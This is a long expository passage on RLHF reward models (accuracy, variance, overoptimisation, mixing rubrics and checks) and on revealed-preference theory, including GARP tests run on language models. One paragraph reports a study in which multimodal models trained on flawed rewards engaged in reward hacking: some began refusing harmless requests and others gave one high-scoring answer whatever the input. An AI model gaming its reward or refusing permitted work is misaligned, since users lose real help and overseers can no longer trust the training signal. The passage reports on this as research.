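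### Images, video and speech

The Bradley-Terry loss works for any output that people can compare. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues listed speech synthesis and music generation among the possible applications. To score images, the developer needs a network that takes both the prompt and the picture as input, but can keep the single output number and the loss. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites projects that have used human preferences to improve image generators and to make written explanations of images match the images more closely.

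People can take in several images at a glance, so image services often show a set and record which one the user picks. Lambert calls this the default for image models. Luce's rule applies directly to these choices, although they don't show how the user would rank the rejected images.

Videos take longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. To save time, Kompatscher and colleagues arranged clips of robot behaviour in a tree of similar movements and let people mark one group of clips as better than another. In simulations of six robotics tasks, the resulting policies earned 69% more reward than policies trained on ordinary pairs. In a separate evaluation with experts, the group method produced 87% more preferences. Some of those preferences may be wrong, since the losing group can contain a clip better than one in the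 winning group. The software learned from the robots' joint angles and positions, so the study is evidence about how people judge video but doesn't test how well a network can score it.

Adding up a reward for each moment suits a running robot but not a generated film, because one frame with a six-fingered hand can spoil the film while barely changing the total. A reward model for speech has to process the sound, because a transcript leaves out tone and pace. DPO has to be adapted for many image generators because it uses the probability of each output. These generators start with random noise and remove it step by step, and calculating the exact probability of the finished picture takes a lot of computation, so developers use approximations.

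*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined what happens when models that handle more than text are trained on flawed rewards. It compared the rewards with the verdicts of an oracle, a more trustworthy judge of whether an answer was correct. After training, the models made errors they had not made before. The oracle rejected a larger share of the outputs whose reward had improved than of outputs overall. Some models began to refuse harmless requests, and others gave much the same high-scoring response whatever the input.

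### How often do reward models match human judgements?

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the annotator's preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing gives 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferences of the annotators who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate at which the annotators agreed with each other, which was 72.6%.

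A reward model could in principle predict an annotator's choices better than a second annotator does, because it can learn the majority view, whereas the second annotator also makes mistakes. Suppose that on every pair the same fraction p of annotators prefers the more popular answer. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 72.6% when p is about 84%. A model that always scored the more popular answer higher would be about 84% accurate. But if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree about 72.6% of the time, and no model could be more accurate than that. The InstructGPT reward model's accuracy could therefore have been close to the best possible or more than 11 percentage points below it.

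Collecting many judgements of each pair would narrow this range. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one pair of summaries from the summarisation data on which annotators split 11 to 11, and another on which they were unanimous. Whatever the reason for the split, no reward model can agree with more than half of the annotators on the first pair.

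A high agreement rate can also come partly from training the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues gave their annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and found that annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Annotators who have learned the researchers' standards will agree more often, but that doesn't show that the system's users share those standards.

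Average accuracy can hide systematic errors. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model gave the original a higher score 97% of the time. It was also nearly as good as people at recognising small improvements in general. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model gave the better version a higher score only 63% of the time, while people chose it 76% of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

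Public benchmarks test different reward models on the same ranked answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four publicly available models that scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench as of March 2025. The top two had 3 billion and 2 billion parameters, while the third had 8 billion. These scores are not comparable with the InstructGPT figures, because benchmark designers can select pairs with a clear winner.

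### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

During policy training, the reward model scores the policy's own answers, which may differ greatly from those in a benchmark. Razin and colleagues fitted five reward models to different mixtures of answers from a public dataset and answers from the policy they wanted to train. They used an existing reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true rewards, so they knew the true reward of every answer. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order.

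| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to dataset answers only | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Fitted to half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Fitted to the policy's answers only | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

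Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give. In a simple policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the reward pushes that number up or down by

push = π(answer) × (r(answer) − average reward)

Suppose a reward model scores gibberish −1, a perfect letter from a specialist lawyer +1, and answers A, B and C 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The order is right, but the policy almost never writes gibberish or the perfect letter, and the training updates from A, B and C are tiny. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make those updates larger, so Razin and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale to compare reward models fairly.

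They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. In the experiment, the squeezed reward model improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the fitted models worked better than the true reward.

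Accuracy still matters. The public reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy the researchers tested, and it produced the largest increase in its own score but not the largest increase in the true reward. They also found that the best reward model depended on the policy being trained, so a developer cannot choose one from a single ranking. Variance matters only for some methods. A developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the reward model to put them in the right order. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it is an indirect measure of a reward that is itself an indirect measure of what people want.

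### When the score rises and quality falls

If training continues long enough, the learned score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. This is called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the policies' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually higher scores went with lower human ratings.

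Some gap between score and quality is unavoidable, because training also favours answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model's errors were unrelated to quality, training would waste some effort but would not push average quality below its starting point. Quality falls below that point only if something raises the score while making answers worse. Length could do this if the reward model raises the score for every extra paragraph and the tenant just wants a letter to send.

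*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with a "gold" reward model in the role of the human judges. The researchers fitted other reward models, called proxies, to its judgements and trained policies against them. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The gain peaks when ln d = a/b − 1. It falls back to zero when d is e times larger, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times the one at the peak.

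In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve its gold score at that distance. Stopping training earlier would apparently have worked as well. Larger policies performed better overall but gained less from training, and their proxy scores overstated the gold score by about as much as those of smaller policies.

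DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred an answer to one from the dataset, and found that the same formula fit the results well. A correction for length changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that quality can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete. It also reports overoptimisation when developers leave the policy unchanged and use the learned score to select among its answers.

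*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of comparison data to the analysis. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula also worked with noisy judgements and different optimisation methods. A formula like this could help a developer decide whether to buy more comparisons or stop training sooner. It still needs testing against people, because answers may mislead them in ways that a gold model does not capture.

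### Combining people, AI judges, rubrics and checks

Using a reward model only where nothing better is available can limit the damage if the model is faulty. A program can instead check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Liu and colleagues count such verifiable rewards, along with feedback from AI systems, among the recent extensions of RLHF.

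Automated checks can also produce comparisons without an annotator. In Lambert's example, a model is asked to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without it. A program confirms which answer obeys the instruction, and that answer becomes the winner. He reports that in narrow areas such pairs can work better than pairs judged for general quality.

When a program cannot check a requirement, an AI judge can apply a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should and shouldn't do. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people supplied only the rubric and a language model made the comparisons. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to check whether answers broke a set of human-written rules, and turned the verdicts into rewards. An AI judge can assess many answers with little human work,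 but its mistakes lead to errors in the reward.

A developer who combines these signals has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose the reward model gives the tenant's letter, A, a score of 2.48 and gives a warm answer with a legal mistake a score of 3. Deducting 0.5 for the mistake leaves the warm answer slightly ahead, at 2.5, while deducting 2 drops it to 1, well behind the letter. Rewards are on a log-odds scale, so deducting 2 divides the answer's odds of winning any comparison by about 7.4. The comparisons don't show how serious a legal mistake is unless annotators noticed it, so the developer has to choose the deduction on other grounds. The developer could instead reject every answer that fails the check, which avoids choosing a number but relies heavily on the check being right.

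Companies still pay for human judgements. Lambert says a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and supplier work out what they want. Arena, which runs a public site where people compare answers from different AI models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling evaluations to businesses.

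AI labs publish little about how they collect this data or combine it with other rewards. Lambert notes that very few open models come with both their human preference data and a description of how the developers collected it, and that labs normally keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI has published a document describing how its models should behave, but outsiders still cannot check whether annotators followed their instructions or whether the trained models reflect the annotators' judgements.

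## When do choices show that someone is maximising a utility?

Economists who study purchases often start by asking whether any utility function could have produced them.

Suppose a shopper spends 5 on apples and pears in each of two weeks. In week 1 apples cost 2 a kilo and pears cost 1, and the shopper buys two kilos of apples and one of pears. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one kilo of apples and two of pears.

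| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg apples, 1 kg pears | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| 1 kg apples, 2 kg pears | 4 | 5 (bought) |

Each week the shopper passed over a basket that cost 1 less than the one they bought. They could have taken the cheaper basket and spent the change on more fruit. If they always prefer more fruit to less, they must have strictly preferred the apple-heavy basket in week 1 and the pear-heavy basket in week 2, so no single utility function fits both purchases.

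### From the weak axiom to GARP

By the 1930s many economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable psychological quantity and used it only to rank baskets of goods. Samuelson thought this left the concept with nothing to explain, and in 1938 he tried to derive the theory of demand from purchases alone. He called the result a "new postulational base", in a passage quoted in Stanley Wong's study of the theory. Vienneau (2009), in *Samuelson's Revealed Preference*, summarises Wong's view that Samuelson meant to replace utility theory rather than supplement it.

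Economists now call Samuelson's central postulate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who buys one basket when they could have afforded another never buys the other when they could afford the first. The fruit shopper violates it. Samuelson also initially postulated that purchases depend only on prices and income, and that doubling all prices and income doesn't change what people buy. He soon pointed out that the weak axiom implies both postulates, because anyone who faces the same affordable baskets twice and buys different ones violates it.

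The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, but a contradiction can involve more than two. In this example, a shopper has 2 to spend each week and buys one kilo of one kind of fruit.

| Week | Apples | Pears | Plums | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | pears |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | plums |

The shopper buys apples in a week when pears are cheaper, pears in a week when plums are cheaper, and plums in a week when apples are cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because the third fruit is too expensive each week. Together they form a cycle, like the preferences of the annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out cycles of any length with the strong axiom of revealed preference. He showed that, under some technical conditions, a consumer who obeys it buys what a utility maximiser would buy. Samuelson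 had wanted to do without utility, but his approach now gave the conditions under which a utility function would fit a consumer's choices. Cycles in which no two choices contradict each other need at least three goods, so the weak axiom is enough when there are only two.

The strong axiom also forbids some harmless variation. At week 1's prices in the first example, one kilo of apples and three of pears would also have cost 5. A shopper who likes that basket as much as the one they bought might take either, but taking each once violates the axiom. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982, allows such ties. It rules out a cycle only if, at some step, the shopper passed over a basket that was strictly cheaper than the one they bought.

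### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker assumed that the economist knows what a consumer would buy at every possible price, but real records contain a limited number of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record fits a utility function in which more is better exactly when the record satisfies GARP. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) includes this among the results, from Samuelson's to Varian's, that clarified what rational consumption means in terms of behaviour.

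One direction is easy to prove. Around a cycle, each basket must have at least as much utility as the next, and strictly more at one step, so the first basket would need more utility than itself. For the other direction, one has to construct a utility function whenever no such cycle exists. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that does this in two steps. The first step finds a number u(t) for the utility of the basket bought in week t, and a positive number λ(t) for the utility of a little extra money that week. For every pair of weeks s and t, these must satisfy the Afriat inequalities:

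u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s in week t − cost of basket t in week t)

If basket s would have cost 2 more than the one bought in week t, its utility can be at most 2λ(t) higher. If it would have cost 1 less, its utility must be at least λ(t) lower.

In the example with apples and pears, each week's rejected basket cost 1 less than the chosen one, so the inequalities are u(2) ≤ u(1) − λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

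Now suppose that in week 2, when apples are cheap, the shopper buys three kilos of apples and one of pears. This basket costs 5 but would have cost 7 in week 1. The inequalities become u(2) ≤ u(1) + 2λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − λ(2), and they hold if u(1) = 0, u(2) = 1 and both λs are 1. The second step turns these numbers into a utility for every basket of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears:

U(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 5 and a + 2b − 4

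Any basket the shopper could afford in week 1 has 2a + b of at most 5, so its utility is at most 0, the utility of the basket they bought. In week 2 the highest utility of any basket they could afford is 1, and they again bought a basket with the highest utility. For longer records, a computer can find the numbers by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities like these.

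### Why the shopper only behaves as if maximising

The theorem shows that a suitable utility function exists, and usually many do, but not that the shopper used one. Someone who always spends half their money on each fruit out of habit buys exactly what a person maximising a × b would buy. Their purchases satisfy GARP at any prices, although they may never have compared two baskets.

The assumption that more is better is also necessary. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without it, a constant utility function would fit every possible record, because a person who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything.

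The constructed utility function is concave, which means that a mixture of two baskets has at least the average of their utilities. Purchases like these cannot test concavity, though economists often assume it. Suppose one shopper has the utility a² + b² and dislikes mixing fruit, while another has the utility a + b and doesn't mind mixing. With 5 to spend and both fruits at a price of 1, the first shopper would get a utility of 25 from all apples or all pears, but only 12.5 from half of each. When the prices differ, both shoppers spend everything on the cheaper fruit, so their purchases are identical. In general, any record of purchases that fits a utility in which more is better also fits a concave one.

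Some other properties are testable, such as smoothness. If a shopper buys the same mixed basket at two different price ratios, no smooth utility function with positive slopes fits, because the ratio of its slopes at that basket would have to equal both price ratios.

### Choices without prices

An annotator choosing between answers has no budget, so there are no prices to compare. The textbook *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, covers this case with a choice rule, which picks one or more acceptable options from each menu. Under the book's weak axiom, if A is acceptable on one menu that contains both A and B, and B is acceptable on another menu that contains both, then A must be acceptable on the second menu too. If the rule satisfies this axiom and covers every menu of two or three options, some consistent ordering of the options explains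 all the choices.

The menus of three are essential because choices between pairs can form a cycle without violating the weak axiom. An annotator who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A satisfies the axiom, because no two answers appear together on more than one menu. If the annotator must also choose one from all three, any choice violates the axiom. Picking A conflicts with having chosen C over A, and picking B or C causes a similar conflict. If a developer collects only pairs, and each pair only once, the weak axiom cannot fail, so the developer has to look for cycles instead.

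### How bad is a contradiction?

GARP either holds or fails, and a single careless purchase can make it fail. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how large the contradictions are, now known as the critical cost efficiency index. It discounts each budget by a factor e, so that a purchased basket counts as preferred only to baskets costing at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest value of e at which the contradictions disappear.

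When e is 0.9, each purchase of apples and pears still shows a strict preference over any basket costing less than 4.50. The rejected baskets cost 4, so the contradiction remains. When e falls to 0.8, the limit is exactly 4 and neither week shows a strict preference, so the index is 0.8. The cycle of apples, pears and plums is more serious and has an index of 0.5, because each rejected fruit cost half as much as the one bought.

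In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, Varian (1990) interprets 1 − e as the share of income that the index allows a consumer to waste, which is 20% for the apples and pears. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a trader could exploit this shopper by each week buying the next week's basket for 4 and selling it to them a week later for 5. Economists call this a money pump, and some use the trader's profit as an alternative measure of inconsistency.

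A single index for a whole record doesn't identify which purchases caused the violations. Varian's version cuts only the budgets that need cutting to break the cycles. Andrews (2026) warns in *Revealed Rationality* that the single index can also miss a violation. If a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, the smallest budget cut removes that comparison, so the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided the chooser always spends the whole budget.

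### Tests on people

Varian applied these measures to 38 long-term patients at a state hospital in Central Islip, New York. The patients earned tokens by working and spent them on things such as cigarettes, milk, clothes and admission to a dance. Over seven weeks, the original experimenters halved some prices and doubled others. Nine patients violated GARP, and their Afriat indices ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Varian used a 95% efficiency threshold, which he admitted he might have chosen "for sentimental reasons", and only five of the 266 weekly baskets fell below it on his own measure.

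*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, designed for comparison with a language model, with 347 participants from a representative US sample. In the basic task, they divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. The goods could be two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Under the standard instructions, people's average index was between 0.963 and 0.985, depending on the goods. In the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected, averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

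These scores need a benchmark, because some sets of prices give people hardly any chance to contradict themselves. Suppose the fruit shopper has 11 to spend in week 2 instead of 5. Everything they could have bought in week 1 costs at most 10 at the new prices, so no choices in the two weeks can conflict. This often happens in household records, where incomes rise over time and relative prices change little.

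Even with budgets of 5 in both weeks, the test is weak. To contradict themselves, the shopper must each week buy a basket they could also have afforded in the other week. Only a third of the baskets on each budget line could have been bought in both weeks. Someone choosing at random along both lines would therefore contradict themselves only one time in nine, and would otherwise look like a utility maximiser.

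Researchers often measure a test's power by the probability that someone choosing at random would violate GARP. Power increases with the number of budgets, because every pair or longer cycle of budgets is another chance for a violation, and 25 budgets contain 300 pairs. When Chen and colleagues simulated random choices on their 25 budgets, 99.9% of the simulated people violated GARP, so the high human scores in that experiment are not an artefact of the prices. But random choice is easy to rule out. The test has no power against a shopper who splits their money in half out of habit, because those choices never violate GARP.

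### The same tests on language models

Chen and colleagues gave the budget tasks to GPT-3.5, the model that then powered ChatGPT. They ran 100 sets of 25 tasks for each pair of goods and told the model to act as a human decision-maker. They then repeated the tasks with the prices worded differently ("Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units"), or with a list of 11 options to choose from. The table gives the average Afriat indices.

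| Goods | People, standard task | GPT-3.5, standard task | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the standard task, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. The fitted utilities imply that it moved points towards the cheaper good, so it wasn't simply splitting its points in half, which would also have scored 1. But rewording the prices lowered its scores sharply, even though the budgets were the same. People's scores fell too, though by less. The result with 11 options is harder to interpret. Dziewulski and colleagues note that even a utility maximiser can violate GARP when goods come only in whole units, and a coarse list of options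 may have a similar effect.

Some later models were less sensitive to the format of the task. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two larger models had average scores of at least 0.994, and the smaller ones had averages between 0.953 and 0.994. Offering a list of 21 options, or putting all 25 tasks in one prompt, made the smaller models less consistent, but the larger ones stayed consistent. Telling a model to act as a person of a certain age or occupation made no significant difference. Andrews cites another study in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Rawat concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

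Budget tasks reveal a model's preferences only through its answers. For models whose internal workings are public, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read the preferences from the model's scores for each possible next word or symbol. The scores are divided by a "temperature" setting, and the model picks each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of the result. This is Luce's rule, so Buchanan and Foster treated the scores as utilities. For other models, they estimated the utilities from repeated choices.

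Researchers asked twelve models to choose between investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models almost never preferred an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk, and they almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. All of them were averse to risk, to different degrees. But the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers reordered the options or added a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. Luce's rule requires the odds between the original two to stay the same when a third is added. The rule holds automatically within a single prompt, but adding an option changes the prompt, which can change the scores the model gives the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so the instability affected choices only when a model was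 close to indifferent.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), used medical decisions instead of budgets. The researchers described patients with possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one prompt, they asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions.

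Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, and the model puts the probability of illness at 30%. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should defer. Yamin and colleagues found that models' actual decisions matched this kind of calculation, using fitted losses, in 61% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, they matched in 85% to 100% of cases.

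The costs that the models reported when asked matched their decisions much less often than the fitted costs did, in 24% to 60% of cases. Part of that gap is expected, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to explain these decisions. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the models usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and some shifted the wrong way.

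This test has a problem with power similar to that of GARP tests. Some models deferred almost every time under the standard prompt. If a model always defers, its choices perfectly match a very low penalty for deferring, whatever the patient's symptoms. A high match rate therefore need not mean that the model weighed the risks.

Andrews proposes using Afriat's test routinely to evaluate and train language models, but reports no experiment of his own. A developer would generate budgets, ask the model to spend them, and penalise it by 1 minus the Afriat index. This requires no human judgements. A model that satisfies GARP on a set of purchases cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same purchases. Because querying a language model costs little, the developer could use many goods and thousands of budgets, which would make the test far more powerful than experiments with two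 goods. Andrews would also repeat the same budgets in different words, so that a model would be penalised if rewording changed its choices.

It is less clear how well the theory applies to language models. Rawat points out that it assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests on language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. It is also not obvious that a model's choices should agree when prompts give it different roles, so Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of tasks and testing consistency only within that batch. He also stresses that even a perfectly consistent model can pursue a terrible objective.

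## When do choices determine a single preference?

A record of purchases can satisfy GARP without determining what the shopper would choose next. For example, the shopper bought two kilos of apples and one of pears in week 1, and three kilos of apples and one of pears in week 2. Both purchases fit a utility function equal to the smaller of 2a + b − 5 and a + 2b − 4, where a and b are the kilos of apples and pears. They fit equally well if the 4 is changed to a 3. But if the shopper is then offered either two kilos of apples with four of pears, or six and a half kilos of apples, the two functions predict opposite choices. The first assigns these baskets utilities of 3 and 2.5, and the second assigns them 3 and 3.5.

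Economists separate three problems. The first, testing, is to check whether any preference fits a finite record of choices, which Afriat's theorem makes possible. The second, integrability, is whether a demand function, which gives the basket someone buys at every combination of prices and income, could come from maximising a utility function. The third, recoverability, is whether only one preference could produce that demand function.

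Hosoya (2016) points out in *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* that economists can only estimate a demand function from purchase data. He still thinks it is worth knowing how to derive a preference from demand, because purchases are direct evidence about demand, while a preference is hidden in someone's mind.

### From demand to utility

The usual route from demand to utility goes through the expenditure function. E(q) is the least money that would leave the shopper as well off at prices q as they are now. If apples go up by a penny a kilo, a shopper who buys two kilos needs about two pence more. The slope of E with respect to each price is therefore the quantity the shopper buys:

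slope of E at q = demand at prices q and income E(q)

The starting condition is that E equals the shopper's actual income at today's prices. Solving such an equation means integrating it, hence the name "integrability."

A shopper who always spends half their money on apples and half on pears buys E/(2q₁) kilos of apples and E/(2q₂) kilos of pears when they spend E at prices q₁ and q₂. Solving for the spending that keeps them equally well off as prices change gives E = k√(q₁q₂), where the constant k depends on where the shopper starts. With an income of 10 and both prices at 1, they buy five kilos of each. If the price of apples rises to 4, they need 20 to be as well off, and they then buy 2.5 kilos of apples and 10 of pears. The product of the two quantities is 25 in both cases. The utility of a basket can be defined as the money needed, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as with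 that basket. With both reference prices at 1, a basket of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears has utility 2√(ab), which ranks baskets the same way as a × b.

Not every demand function has such a solution. With three or more goods, the equations for the different prices can be inconsistent. Where demand is smooth, they are consistent only if a small rise in the price of pears changes purchases of apples by as much as a small rise in the price of apples changes purchases of pears, once the shopper has been compensated for the loss of buying power. E must also be concave, because a shopper can switch away from goods that become more expensive. Hosoya extended the method to demand functions with kinks, such as that of a shopper who buys no pears below a certain income.

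### Why demand at every price may not be enough

Even unlimited data on demand can fit more than one preference. Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, gave conditions that prevent this. The preference must satisfy a Lipschitz condition and be continuous, so that tiny changes to two baskets don't reverse a strict preference between them. The shopper must also prefer more to less and strictly prefer a mixture of two equally good baskets to either one. Two shoppers who meet these conditions and buy the same baskets at all prices have the same preference.

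Without the Lipschitz condition, two different preferences can satisfy the other conditions and still produce the same purchases at every price. Mas-Colell's paper includes an example of this by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) explain in *Exact inference from finite market data* that the two preferences in the example rank some pair of baskets in opposite orders.

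This can happen because a purchase shows only the rate at which the shopper would trade one good for another at the basket they bought. In a diagram of baskets, that rate is the slope of the indifference curve, which joins baskets the shopper likes equally. Even if an economist knows the slope at every basket, more than one curve through the same basket may fit. Suppose the slope at height h above some line is 2√h. A curve that starts on the line could stay on it, with h = 0, or rise as h = t², where t is the horizontal distance from the start. Both curves have the required slope at every point. This is possible because √h changes infinitely fast at h = 0.

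The Lipschitz condition excludes this behaviour by limiting how unevenly neighbouring indifference curves can squeeze together. As Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021) state it in *Exact inference from finite market data*, the condition requires a fixed number H for each bounded range of baskets. If the shopper likes baskets x and y equally, and a third basket z is close to x, then the distance from x to the nearest basket at least as good as z can be at most H times the corresponding distance from y. The condition fails if, as the curves get closer, the gaps near x are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, while the corresponding gaps near y are 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001 and so on. The ratios are then 10, 100, 1,000 and keep growing, so no fixed H is large enough.

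Hosoya uses a related condition on demand itself. At given prices, a small change in income changes purchases by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The expenditure equation then has at most one solution from any starting point, by a standard theorem on differential equations. Kübler and colleagues note that every preference that leads to such demand is Lipschitz in Mas-Colell's sense, but that some Lipschitz preferences don't lead to such demand.

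In 1978 Mas-Colell moved from complete demand functions to growing records of purchases. He assumed that demand responds to income in this limited way and added a condition on behaviour at extreme prices. Under these assumptions, as the observed prices come to fill the whole range, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing record converges to the true preference. An economist may therefore use any construction that fits the record, including Afriat's, even though Afriat's produces a utility function made of flat pieces that looks nothing like the shopper's.

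### Choices between pairs

Comparisons of two options avoid Shapley's problem. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, observe that the two preferences in his example have the same rates of exchange but rank some pairs of baskets differently. Someone who can offer those pairs directly will see the difference, whereas a shopper always chooses from a budget that contains many other baskets.

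An annotator who picks A over B may like B just as much, so any set of pairwise comparisons, however large, is consistent with total indifference among the options. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, worked out which assumptions are enough to rule out this indifference.

Their main assumption is local strictness. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y, with x′ strictly better than y′. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures the legal detail in an answer to the tenant. An annotator who always prefers more detail has a locally strict preference, but one who doesn't care about differences between 0.4 and 0.6 does not, because any two answers close to 0.5 are tied. Local strictness still allows ties. A shopper with the utility a × b likes many baskets equally, but adding a little fruit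 to any of them breaks the tie.

Local strictness guarantees that enough comparisons can distinguish two different preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben have different preferences, so that for some pair Ann finds x at least as good as y while Ben strictly prefers y. By local strictness, there is a pair x′ and y′ very close to x and y for which Ann strictly prefers x′. Ben still strictly prefers y′, because his preference is continuous. Ann and Ben also disagree in this way about every pair close enough to x′ and y′. If the options in the experiment eventually come close to every possible option, and the experimenter eventually compares all of them with each other, Ann and Ben will answer one of those comparisons differently.

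Requiring each candidate preference to be locally strict is still not enough to determine a single preference. Suppose the annotator prefers more detail, and the least detailed answer in the comparisons has a detail of 0.05. One candidate utility starts at 1 for an answer with no detail, drops to 0 at a detail of 0.01, and then climbs back to 1 at full detail. It ranks every tested answer correctly but rates an answer with no detail as highly as the most detailed one. Testing an answer with a detail of 0.005 would rule out this candidate, but a similar one with its dip at 0.001 would still fit. Chambers and colleagues report that, whatever the true preference, there are locally strict preferences that fit every comparison so far but converge to total indifference as the data grow. The utilities for these preferences can rise and fall ever more rapidly between the tested options.

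The remedy is to restrict the candidate preferences in advance to a closed family, one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If every member is locally strict, total indifference cannot be the limit. Chambers and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, any preferences from such a family that fit the data converge to the same preference.

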